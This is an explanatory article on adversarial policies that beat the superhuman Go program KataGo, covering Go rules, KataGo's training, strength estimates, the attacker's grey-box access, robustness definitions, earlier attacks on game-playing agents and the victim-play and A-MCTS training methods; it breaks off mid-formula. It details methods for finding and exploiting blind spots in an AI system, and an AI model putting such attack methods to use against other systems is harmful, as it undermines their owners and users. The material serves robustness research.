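# Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs: the attacks, the defences and what they show

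## Go, KataGo and how such programs choose their moves

KataGo is a free computer program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers trained other programs whose only skill was beating it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of these attackers won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but loses to human amateurs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of repairing the weakness, and newly trained attackers overcame all three.

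### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a 19×19 grid. Black starts. Once placed, a stone never moves, though the opponent may remove it. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) gives the complete rules in ten lines, and the experiments on KataGo used a slightly modified version of them.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a stone in the corner has two, and a large group can have a dozen or more. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it, and all its stones come off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means that the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Groups of any size can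 be captured, and losing one of sixty stones usually decides the game.

Groups survive by making eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Suppose White has surrounded a black group that has one eye. White can fill the outside liberties first and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This fails if the group has two separate eyes, because a white stone in either eye has no liberties while the other eye still gives Black one. A group with two eyes is permanently alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, even though its stones are still on the board, and experienced players tend to leave it there and play elsewhere. When two surrounded groups of opposite colours each have fewer than two eyes, the outcome often depends on who fills the other's liberties first, and a player who miscounts by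 one can lose the whole group. Much of the skill in Go is telling living groups from dead ones long before anyone plays the position out.

A seki is a standoff in which two opposing groups share their last liberties. Whoever plays on a shared point exposes their own stones to capture, so both players stay away. Neither is forced to play there, because a player may pass at any turn, though two passes in a row end the game. In one position shown by Wang and colleagues, Black passes, leaves a seki in the corner alone and wins by 8.5 points. If Black plays into the seki instead, White captures the stones there and wins by 25.5.

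In some Go positions, one player can capture a single stone, the other can capture the capturing stone, and the two could repeat this for ever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding the immediate recapture. A player who wants to retake must first move elsewhere, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer, and an exchange of such threats is called a "ko fight". Superko goes further and forbids recreating any earlier position in the game. Positional superko compares only the stones on the board, while situational superko also takes into account whose turn it is.

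Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their colour surrounds. Japanese players count territory and captured stones instead, with almost the same result. White receives a fixed bonus called komi for moving second. The American Go Association sets it at 7.5 points, and Wang and colleagues used 6.5; the half point rules out ties. A weaker player may start with handicap stones already on the board, usually from two to nine, and nine stones are an enormous head start.

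Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. Strict computer rules have no such step, so every stone left on the board counts. This difference later contributed to a dispute over the first attack. KataGo's version makes one exception by not counting enemy stones stranded inside areas whose ownership is certain. To identify these areas, it uses pass-alive groups, which KataGo's rules page defines as groups that the opponent could not capture even with any number of moves in a row.

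### A network, a search and games against itself

Go was hard for computers for a long time. It has roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions and about 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and nobody managed to write a formula for judging positions as programmers had done for chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers, or weights, are adjusted during training. It learned partly from 30 million positions in expert human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi. Most strong Go programs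 since then follow AlphaZero's design.

The network in such a program takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ assigns a probability to every legal move, which gives a rough first ranking of the moves. The value output $v$ estimates who will win, and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

A program could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. To do better it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, called a playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every fork it takes the move $a$ with the highest score on a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo. In shorter symbols it reads

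$$\text{score}(a) = q_a + k\, p_a\, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a}$$

Here $q_a$ is the average value of all the positions examined so far after that move, $p_a$ is the move's policy probability, $n_a$ is the number of playouts that have taken it, $n$ is the total number of playouts for all the moves from the same position, and $k$ is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The first term favours moves that have led to high values so far, and the second favours moves with high policy probabilities that the search has rarely tried. When a playout reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it and includes the resulting value in the averages for the moves that led there. After the last playout, the program either plays the most visited move or picks a move at random, with more visited moves more likely to be picked.

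The policy therefore strongly influences which moves the search examines. After 100 playouts, an untried move with a policy probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.11 from the second term. An untried move with a probability of 0.01% gets 0.0011, and would need a million playouts to reach the same bonus. More search can correct a bad first guess, but slowly if the guess was very bad. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to pick whatever looks best for the opponent, so in effect the program plans against a copy of itself.

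Researchers measure search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move (the papers use "playouts" almost interchangeably). With one visit, the program does no search and chooses its move using only the policy.

Training starts from random weights, and the program plays both sides. For each position it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

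$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value output to match the actual results, the second trains the policy to match the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The procedure works because a search usually finds better moves than the policy alone. As the policy learns those moves, later searches start from better guesses, and this repeats over millions of games. Random noise in the move probabilities varies the games, but nearly everything the network learns still comes from positions that two copies of the same player choose to reach.

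### What KataGo adds

David J. Wu created KataGo and remains its main developer. He wrote the 2019 paper while at the trading firm Jane Street. He wanted to get AlphaZero's results with far less computing. His main run of 2019 used about 27 V100 chips, Nvidia processors common in data centres, for 19 days, or 1.4 chip-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, took about 74 chip-years. KataGo was slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against it when both programs used 1,600 playouts a move.

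KataGo trained faster partly because its network had more to predict. A win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board went wrong. KataGo's network also predicts the final score, the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board at the end, so an error about one corner produces a correction aimed at that corner. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions in shorter test runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The ownership and next-move predictions only speed up training, and KataGo does not use them to choose its moves. The ownership prediction makes KataGo's later failure odder, because the most effective attack causes it to misjudge whether a large group will survive, which the network had been trained to predict, point by point, over tens of millions of games.

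Wu also gave the network some facts about Go that AlphaZero's had to learn. The input marks stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties; the network must infer higher counts from the arrangement of stones. Other inputs mark moves that ko or superko forbids, pass-alive areas, and ladders. A ladder is a sequence in which one player repeatedly gives atari and the fleeing group never gains enough liberties to escape. It can run for dozens of moves, but every move is forced, so a short conventional routine can solve it and pass the answer to the network. Without these hand-coded inputs and a few small shortcuts for the end of the game, training took about 1.55 times as long.

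The network was convolutional until recently. Each layer computes its result for a point mainly from a 3×3 patch around it, so information about a stone spreads across the board layer by layer. Wu added global pooling, which feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back to every point.

After three private training runs in 2019 and 2020, some supported by Jane Street, Wu opened the training to the public in November 2020. Volunteers download the current network, let it play against itself on their own graphics cards and upload the games. By November 2026, KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors and 106 million training games from the public run. According to the site, self-play switched in late August 2026 to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

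The attackers' first target was a much older product of this run, a convolutional network with 40 blocks of layers. It was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating when Wang and colleagues did their main experiments. They call it "Latest" and Tseng and colleagues call it "base-victim", but it is called "the 2022 network" here to avoid confusion. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took roughly 15,900 V100 GPU-days or more, where a GPU-day is one such chip running for a day. They started from the 6,730 GPU-days recorded for KataGo's last private run and scaled that figure up by the amount of training data added since.

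### How strong the 2022 network was

The claim that a weak player beat a superhuman one depends on how strong KataGo was. The 2022 network never played a formal match against top professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly, in Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win about ten games for every loss. The top human on goratings.org was rated 3,845 at the time.

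| Search per move | Estimated Elo | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | a weak professional |
| 8 playouts | 3,063 | a player in the world's top 500 |
| 512 playouts | 4,500 | 655 points above the top human |

The researchers start from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while searching 80,000 positions a move. They assumed from this that it would win at least 90% of games against the best human, and so rated it 400 points higher, at 4,245. Facebook's final version was about 150 points stronger, or 4,395. The best network from Wu's original paper was about level with that version, so they give it the same rating at the same depth of search. Cutting its search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowers its rating by about 834 points. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against this weakened version, which puts it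 about 823 points lower still. Subtracting both amounts from 4,395 gives the 2022 network a rating of 2,738. The researchers estimated the gains from search using games among KataGo networks, and they call the program superhuman beyond 128 playouts.

The figure for KataGo's strength without search has some independent support. On the online server KGS, a slightly earlier KataGo network playing without search ranked about level with top-100 European players. This is only rough evidence, because people play less carefully online, some cheat, and anyone can play an unchanging bot repeatedly until they find a way to beat it.

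The main estimate may be too high, because twenty wins in twenty games statistically supports only a win rate of at least about 83% against those professionals. Using 83% instead of 90% lowers every figure in the table by some 120 points. At 512 playouts KataGo would still be more than 500 points above the top human. The 128-playout threshold for superhuman play is less certain. Linear interpolation between the table's last two rows gives a rating near 4,020, or about 3,900 after the correction, which is only just above the best human. The main tests of the attack used 4,096 visits, where KataGo's lead over humans is not in doubt. Later networks need less search, and Tseng and colleagues place the superhuman threshold of the December 2023 network at 64 visits.

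A more basic assumption is that strength is transitive, meaning that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. According to KataGo's published run history, its ratings may not carry over fully to other programs, or even to other KataGo networks when the gap in strength is large. The assumption seems to hold well enough to support the estimates above when opponents are trying to play good Go. It fails completely for an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, so no Elo rating can describe that opponent's strength.

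## Setting the terms of the test: the attacker's access and what counts as an exploit

The researchers could not use Elo ratings to judge an attacker, so they needed another measure. They also had to decide what the attacker was allowed to know about KataGo, because enough access makes the task trivial.

### What the attacker may do

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Wang and colleagues call the KataGo network under attack the victim and the program trained to beat it the adversary. During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

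The victim is frozen: its weights stay fixed while the adversary trains. This follows the framework of Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, and it turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Suppose the adversary plays move $a$ in position $s$, and the victim answers with move $b$, chosen by its fixed strategy $\pi_v$. The adversary's next position is then

$$s' = T(s, a, b), \qquad b \sim \pi_v$$

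where $T$ stands for the rules of the game. Since $\pi_v$ never changes, the adversary can treat the victim's replies as part of the rules. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, then applies. A victim that kept learning would be a moving target.

Gleave and colleagues argue that frozen victims are realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. KataGo's volunteers keep producing new networks, but each network is fixed once released.

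The attacker also has grey-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has roughly this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers gave up an advantage. An attacker with the weights could copy the victim and win half the games without any training. It could also calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output, which is the usual way to fool image classifiers.

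Grey-box access still gives an attacker much more than Gleave and colleagues did, since they let the attacker observe only the victim's moves. An attacker would have no more than that against a company that runs its program on its own servers and returns only moves. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on programs that the adversary had never trained against.

### Exploitability

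Game theorists measure the weakness of a fixed strategy by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against it beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Let $u(\pi_a, \pi_v)$ be the adversary's average result against the victim, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let $v^*$ be its average result if both sides played perfectly. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_a} u(\pi_a, \pi_v) - v^*$$

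The strategy that reaches the maximum is called a best response. A perfect player has zero exploitability, since even a best response gets no more than $v^*$ against it.

Nobody knows $v^*$ for Go on a full board, but Timbers, Bard and colleagues remove it from the formula in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) by averaging over both colours. The value of perfect play to Black is the negative of its value to White, so the two cancel, leaving only the best response's average result. An adversary that wins 97% of its games, playing half of them with each colour, therefore scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

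The formula takes the maximum over every possible strategy, and a trained adversary is only one of them. The adversary's result is therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The true value may be much higher, so a failed attack proves very little about whether the victim can be exploited.

Poker shows how loose such a bound can be. An earlier method called local best response won 522 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the poker program Slumbot. The same method won 4,020 when its designers gave it more bet sizes but limited it to checking or calling in the first two rounds of betting. Slumbot was equally weak in both tests, so the first attack had missed most of the weakness. Researchers have computed exact exploitability for a form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go is far too large for this.

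Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's exploitability must be above zero, because no program can play a game this complex perfectly. They wanted to know how hard its weaknesses are to find.

### Telling an exploit from better play

A high win rate alone does not show that an adversary has found an exploit, because a stronger Go player also wins. Anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, or by letting the copy search deeper before each move. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computing the adversary used in training and during games.

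Beating KataGo with little training compute isn't enough to count as an attack either. Someone might discover a more efficient training method and produce a better player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack, though it would be an important result. They were looking for non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Here the third player is a human amateur. An adversary that loses to amateurs cannot be beating KataGo through general skill at Go, so it must be using a weakness specific to KataGo.

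The compute criterion still matters, because it determines who could carry out the attack. The original cyclic adversary, which captures ring-shaped groups, took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train the 2022 network, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10%. The percentages differ because the later paper estimates KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days instead of about 15,900.

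### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues, who set out to repair KataGo, needed to define a successful repair. Researchers often call an image classifier robust if it gives the same answer when an image changes by less than some small amount. Go has no obvious equivalent because moving a single stone can change who wins, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three other definitions.

Human robustness requires that a system not make serious mistakes that a person would avoid. A hypothetical all-knowing observer can stop the game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the moves. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, could consistently and intentionally get a much better result. KataGo fails against the cyclic attack because an amateur who took over in time would capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the ring was in danger.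 Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can do this virtually every time.

The word "intentionally" excludes moves that are good only by accident. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to stop an adversary from using those stones later. They would lose this protection once they learned to play better.

Training-compute robustness concerns the price of an attack. For a program $\pi$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, it is

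$$R_p(\pi) = \min \{\, \text{compute to train } \pi_{\text{adv}} : \pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than $\pi$ does. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games after using about 10% of the victim's training compute, so with $p = 0.03$ the 2022 network's robustness is at most 10% of its own training cost. A cheaper attack might exist, so experiments can only give an upper limit. For $p = 0.5$ the limit can never exceed 100%, because an attacker could repeat the victim's whole training and win half the games.

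The third definition, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is inference-compute robustness, or how quickly a program overcomes an attack as its search increases. They compare this with how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed, for example at 512 visits a move. Extra search soon gives the program a large advantage over this copy. If its results against an adversary improve much more slowly, it lacks this kind of robustness. The 2022 network lost 97% of its games to the original cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits a move, and still lost 72% at ten million.

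A program can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. For example, it might take a great deal of compute to attack, but when an attack works, the program might lose through a blunder that any amateur would avoid.

### Why self-play was expected to remove such flaws

There were good reasons to expect KataGo to do well on all of these measures. It trained against an opponent that always played to win, so any weakness that was easy to find should have lost it games and disappeared. Image classifiers become somewhat more robust when developers train them on images designed to fool them, and self-play seems to provide similar training.

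Theory seemed to support this. Wang and colleagues cite work on fictitious play that goes back to George Brown in 1951. Fictitious play is an idealised form of self-play in which, each round, both players adopt a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium strategy in such a game has an exploitability of zero.

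The averaging is essential. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that only learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock for ever. A program that responds to the whole history also keeps switching, but its average play approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training resembles fictitious play only loosely, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent games, and its search finds a better move rather than a best response.

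Wang and colleagues cite *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would be a further reason to expect this gap to matter little in practice. Early in training, self-play might cycle among strategies that beat one another, but among very strong players the better one should nearly always win. By this reasoning, a program at KataGo's level should not lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

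The attack contradicts that expectation but doesn't show which part of the argument is wrong. Go may have more rock-paper-scissors cycles at high skill than the argument assumes, or KataGo may be further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem.

### Earlier attacks on game-playing programs

Gleave and colleagues had already shown that self-play could leave large weaknesses. Their victims were simulated humanoid robots playing simple sports. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against old versions of their opponents, while the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long.

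The adversarial blocker never stands up, but drops to the ground in a contorted position. The runner fails to reach the line in 86% of games against it, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical value. The runner then lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

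Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so the adversary had found something more specific than behaviour the victim had not seen before. But the robots were poor athletes by human standards, and in such games a small change in a victim's movements can make it lose. A more capable victim might not have had these weaknesses.

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked their own AlphaZero-style Go programs. They trained an attacker to approximate the best response to a victim, using tree search in which the victim's own policy output predicted its replies. They first compared two victims that had learned to judge positions in different ways, each using 800 simulations a move. The weaker victim won only 23% of games against the stronger, but the attacker beat the stronger one about 40% of the time and the weaker one about 20%,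 so a developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the more exploitable program.

Timbers and colleagues greatly improved the attack by training it first against a victim with one simulation and then raising the number in stages to 800. They report results of around 90% with this approach. Wang and colleagues, reading the published training curves, put the win rate at 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. They estimate that the victim with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. Because its strength was uncertain, the experiment came close to showing that a superhuman Go program could have such a weakness but did not settle the question. The program was also proprietary, so outsiders could not examine it as they could KataGo.

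Another way to look for blind spots is to change the board directly. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added one or two stones, usually inside territory that already belonged to one side. They used a strong version of KataGo, searching 800 simulations, to check that the extra stones barely changed either player's chances. They then looked for positions where a weaker version played well before the change and badly after it.

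In tests on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, adding two stones made KataGo with 50 simulations badly misjudge who was winning in 58% of the games and choose a losing move in 68%. The paper's abstract instead gives 58% for losing moves. A game counts towards these figures if the error occurred in at least one of its altered positions, which averaged about 600,000 per game. Three amateur players quickly recognised 90% of a sample of the additions as meaningless. They could also confirm every losing move by networks playing without search, but only 70% of those by programs that searched, whose mistakes were subtler.

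Wang and colleagues object that these positions could not arise in a real attack. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input, and the altered history implies that KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force such a move would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. Lan and colleagues also found that their attack often worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move. In their main example, KataGo found the right reply once the input showed a relevant move as the most recent one. They acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into one of these positions. Their work is good evidence that KataGo misjudges some simple positions, but not that an opponent could exploit this over a whole game.

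### Why KataGo, and what people already knew about its blind spots

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it uses search to check its initial move choices before playing. Go also seemed to favour robustness because, as Tseng and colleagues note, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. A program also need not sacrifice ordinary performance to resist attack, since both mean beating the opponent. If KataGo failed, systems with fewer of these advantages would probably be vulnerable too.

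Wang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of Go programs, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu. Many programs struggle with ladders even with thousands of playouts a move, because the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. In slightly unusual positions that an intermediate human would have judged correctly, programs have also failed to see that a very large group was about to be captured. KataGo's hand-coded inputs for ladders and liberties reduce both problems. Some opening sequences, notably variations of Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, require strange moves that programs tend to miss, so Wu added a large collection of them to KataGo's training.

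These repairs all depended on somebody noticing the problem first. Most programs have no dedicated fix for Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. It wins only occasionally, because over a long game an ordinary good move usually breaks the symmetry. None of these weaknesses gave an opponent a reliable way to beat a top program that was searching deeply.

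The project grew out of a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them all, which traps a large white group on the right. The strategy is simple. Black connects two columns as soon as White plays between them, and connects any other pair if White plays elsewhere. Yet when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because the task is long, and Black must answer every threat or lose the game. The position looks nothing like a normal game, and KataGo would probably never let an opponent build it. To win by exploiting a blind spot like this, an attacker would have to find one that it could reach from an empty board, using only legal moves, while KataGo was trying to win.

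## Training an adversary against a frozen program

Michael Dennis had built his problem position by hand. To look for weaknesses that could arise in a real game, Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method to train an adversary against it. They kept KataGo's type of network, its hand-coded inputs and most of its training procedure, but changed who plays the training games and how the search predicts the opponent's replies.

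### Victim-play

In self-play, one network plays both sides and learns from both sides' moves. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn. The researchers left out KataGo's moves because training on them would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.

Training repeats the same cycle many times:

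1. The adversary plays games against the current victim, using 600 visits for each of its moves. The victim uses however many visits the researchers have chosen.
2. At each of the adversary's turns, the software records the position and the share of visits that the search gave to each move. After the game it adds the result, the score and the final owner of each point.
3. The network trains on random batches of 256 positions from the recent games. It uses each position up to four times, then waits for new games.
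4. The updated network plays the next games. KataGo's original training run first required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one, but the researchers dropped this test because training was stable without it.
5. Once the adversary wins more than a set share of its games, a stronger victim replaces the current one.

The pool of recent positions starts at 250,000 and grows more slowly than the data. Once a run has produced 100 million positions, the pool covers only about the latest 7.7 million, according to Tseng and colleagues' formula. Games against early victims eventually drop out, so the network comes to specialise in its current victim.

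Victim-play also lets the adversary specialise in a single trick. The victim is frozen, so it never learns to counter the trick, and the adversary can keep improving it. Training does little to reward learning any part of Go that the trick doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues narrowed the task further by switching off most of the variation in KataGo's self-play. KataGo normally varies the komi and other rules and includes handicap games, partly so that people can use the program as a teacher in many settings. The researchers kept its mix of board sizes, so only 35% of the training games were on the full 19×19 board and the rest were on smaller boards, down to 7×7.

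### Searching against an opponent that makes mistakes

An adversary that used ordinary tree search would be planning against a copy of itself instead of against KataGo.

The earlier formula for choosing moves applies when the searching player is to move. At the opponent's turns, ordinary search reverses the signs. If $q_a$ is always the average value for the searching player, the two rules are

$$\text{own turn:}\quad \max_a \left[\, q_a + k\,p_a \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a} \right] \qquad\quad \text{opponent's turn:}\quad \min_a \left[\, q_a - k\,p_a \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a} \right]$$

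The other symbols mean the same as before. The second rule leads the search towards the replies that are worst for the searching player. With enough playouts, the value of a move approaches its value against the best reply.

Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, keeps the first rule and replaces the second. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's own network on the position and picks a reply $b$ at random from the resulting probabilities:

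$$b \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker needs grey-box access for this step. If the victim's policy assigns a 70% probability to a terrible reply in some position, about 70% of the playouts that reach the position will continue with it.

A-MCTS also changes which positions count. Each position $x$ in the tree has a weight:

$$w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the adversary is to move} \\ 1 & \text{if the game has ended} \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game continues} \end{cases}$$

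The averages $q_a$ and the counts $n_a$ then include only positions with a weight of 1. The adversary picks its move at random, with a higher probability for moves with higher weighted counts. Wang and colleagues don't explain the zero weight. The likely reason is that the adversary's network trains only on positions where the adversary is to move, so its value estimates for other positions would be unreliable.

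An invented example shows how much the change matters. Suppose the adversary is in a poor position with two candidate moves. The sound move is worth −0.6, equivalent to winning one game in five. The other move sets a trap. The adversary wins (+1) if the victim misses it and loses (−1) otherwise. The victim's policy gives a total probability of 0.9 to replies that miss the trap.

Ordinary search finds the correct reply and values the trap at −1, so the adversary plays the sound move and usually loses. A-MCTS values the trap at

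$$0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$$

and the adversary plays it. Against a victim that really does choose its moves straight from its policy, the adversary now wins nine games in ten.

Now suppose the victim searches before it moves, which reduces its error rate in this position from 90% to 40%. The trap is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but A-MCTS still values it at +0.8. The mistake does no harm here, because −0.2 is still better than the alternative's −0.6. The trap is the better choice whenever the victim errs more than 20% of the time. But if the adversary also had a safe move worth +0.5, it would still choose the trap, which loses more often than it wins.

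Something similar happened in real games. An expert player on the team studied ten games that a ring-capturing adversary had lost to a victim with 1,600 visits. In four, the adversary could have captured the crucial group at once or on its next turn, but it let the victim save it. The expert traced some of these failures to the adversary's search, which predicted that the victim would not defend and that the capture could wait. The real victim had detected the threat through its own search and was about to defend.

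Training probably reduces this error. The value output learns from the results of real games, in which the victim did search, so its estimate for a position before the trap should reflect how often such traps succeed. But the error remains wherever the search tree extends past the victim's reply.

### Better predictions at a higher price

Wang and colleagues trained both of their main adversaries with the method described so far, A-MCTS-S, where the final S stands for "sample". It models a victim that plays without search almost perfectly, except that KataGo can average its network's results over several rotated and reflected copies of the board when it chooses a move this way, while A-MCTS-S uses only one copy. A variant called A-MCTS-S++ also does the averaging, but predicting the victim then takes up to eight times as much computation. The original cyclic adversary did no better with A-MCTS-S++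 against a victim with 4,096 visits.

Even the lower-compute version of the attack uses most of its computation to run the victim's network. According to Tseng and colleagues, about half of the adversary's 600 visits run that network. It has 46.6 million parameters, against about 1 million for the adversary's, and each run takes roughly 48 times as much arithmetic. When the adversary plays against the 2022 network, running that network therefore accounts for about 98% of the arithmetic in the adversary's own search.

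A-MCTS-R, the recursive variant, deals with the larger problem that the victim also searches. Whenever the adversary's search reaches one of the victim's turns, it runs a new search from the victim's side and uses the result as the predicted reply. If this search uses the real victim's settings, the prediction is as accurate as possible, although both searches involve some chance and may still pick different moves. The method multiplies the computing needed for the adversary's search by the victim's number of visits, so against a victim with 4,096 visits, each move would take about 4,096 times as much.

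A-MCTS-R's better predictions can raise an adversary's win rate substantially. The pass adversary, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, won 88% of its games against the 2022 network at 8 visits with A-MCTS-R but only 15% with A-MCTS-S. An unfinished version of the cyclic adversary also did better with A-MCTS-R. The finished version already won so often with A-MCTS-S that the researchers could not measure any improvement against victims with up to 128 visits, and testing the full A-MCTS-R search against victims with many more visits would have taken too much compute.

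Simulating only part of the victim's search may be enough. In 50 games that Wang and colleagues examined against a victim with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of those five games and let the adversary choose again, simulating the victim with different amounts of search. It found the right move with 10 simulated visits in two positions and 100 in a third, but needed 10,000 and 100,000 in the other two. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim's million.

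This test was bound to favour the recursive search, since the researchers chose positions where the method that needs less computation had already failed. They also played whole games against a victim with 8,192 visits, and the win rate tended to rise as the simulated search got deeper. With only 48 games for each setting, the rise was uneven.

The fourth variant, A-MCTS-VM, is only a proposal. The attacker would take a copy of the victim's network and train it further to predict the moves the victim actually plays after searching. Each prediction would take the same amount of compute as in A-MCTS-S but could be more accurate. But copying the network requires access to its weights, which breaks the grey-box rule. An attacker could instead train a predictor from random weights just by watching the victim play. In simulated robot tasks, other researchers needed tens of millions of time steps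 for this kind of imitation, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to take even more.

### Learning from lost games

The adversary's network starts with random weights because the grey-box rule prevents it from starting as a copy of the victim. Wang and colleagues also hoped that a random start would encourage the adversary to explore unusual strategies instead of becoming a slightly better Go player.

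The network an adversary starts from can affect which weakness it learns to exploit. In one experiment, the researchers started an adversary from an early KataGo network and trained it against a version of the 2022 network modified to stop it passing too early. This adversary learned to set up seki, standoffs in which neither side should move. The modified victim was not allowed to pass, so it had to play into the standoff and lost its stones. The attack failed against the ordinary 2022 network because that network could pass.

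The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for the 2022 network. Wu used networks of this size for only about the first 18 hours of KataGo's 19-day run in 2019 before moving to a larger one. Such a small network takes little compute to run and train, and it makes it less likely that the adversary is winning through superior general knowledge of Go.

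An adversary that starts from random weights loses every game to a strong program. Since every recorded result is −1, its value output learns to predict −1 everywhere. The $q_a$ term in the search formula is then the same for every move, so the search picks the move with the largest $p_a/(1+n_a)$. Over many playouts, the number of visits to each move becomes roughly proportional to its policy probability. The policy is supposed to learn from the search, but the search now returns nearly the same probabilities that the policy supplied, so there is nothing to learn apart from random noise.

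KataGo's additional predictions get around part of this problem, because the score and the final owner of each point differ from one lost game to the next. For ownership, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-w_o \sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

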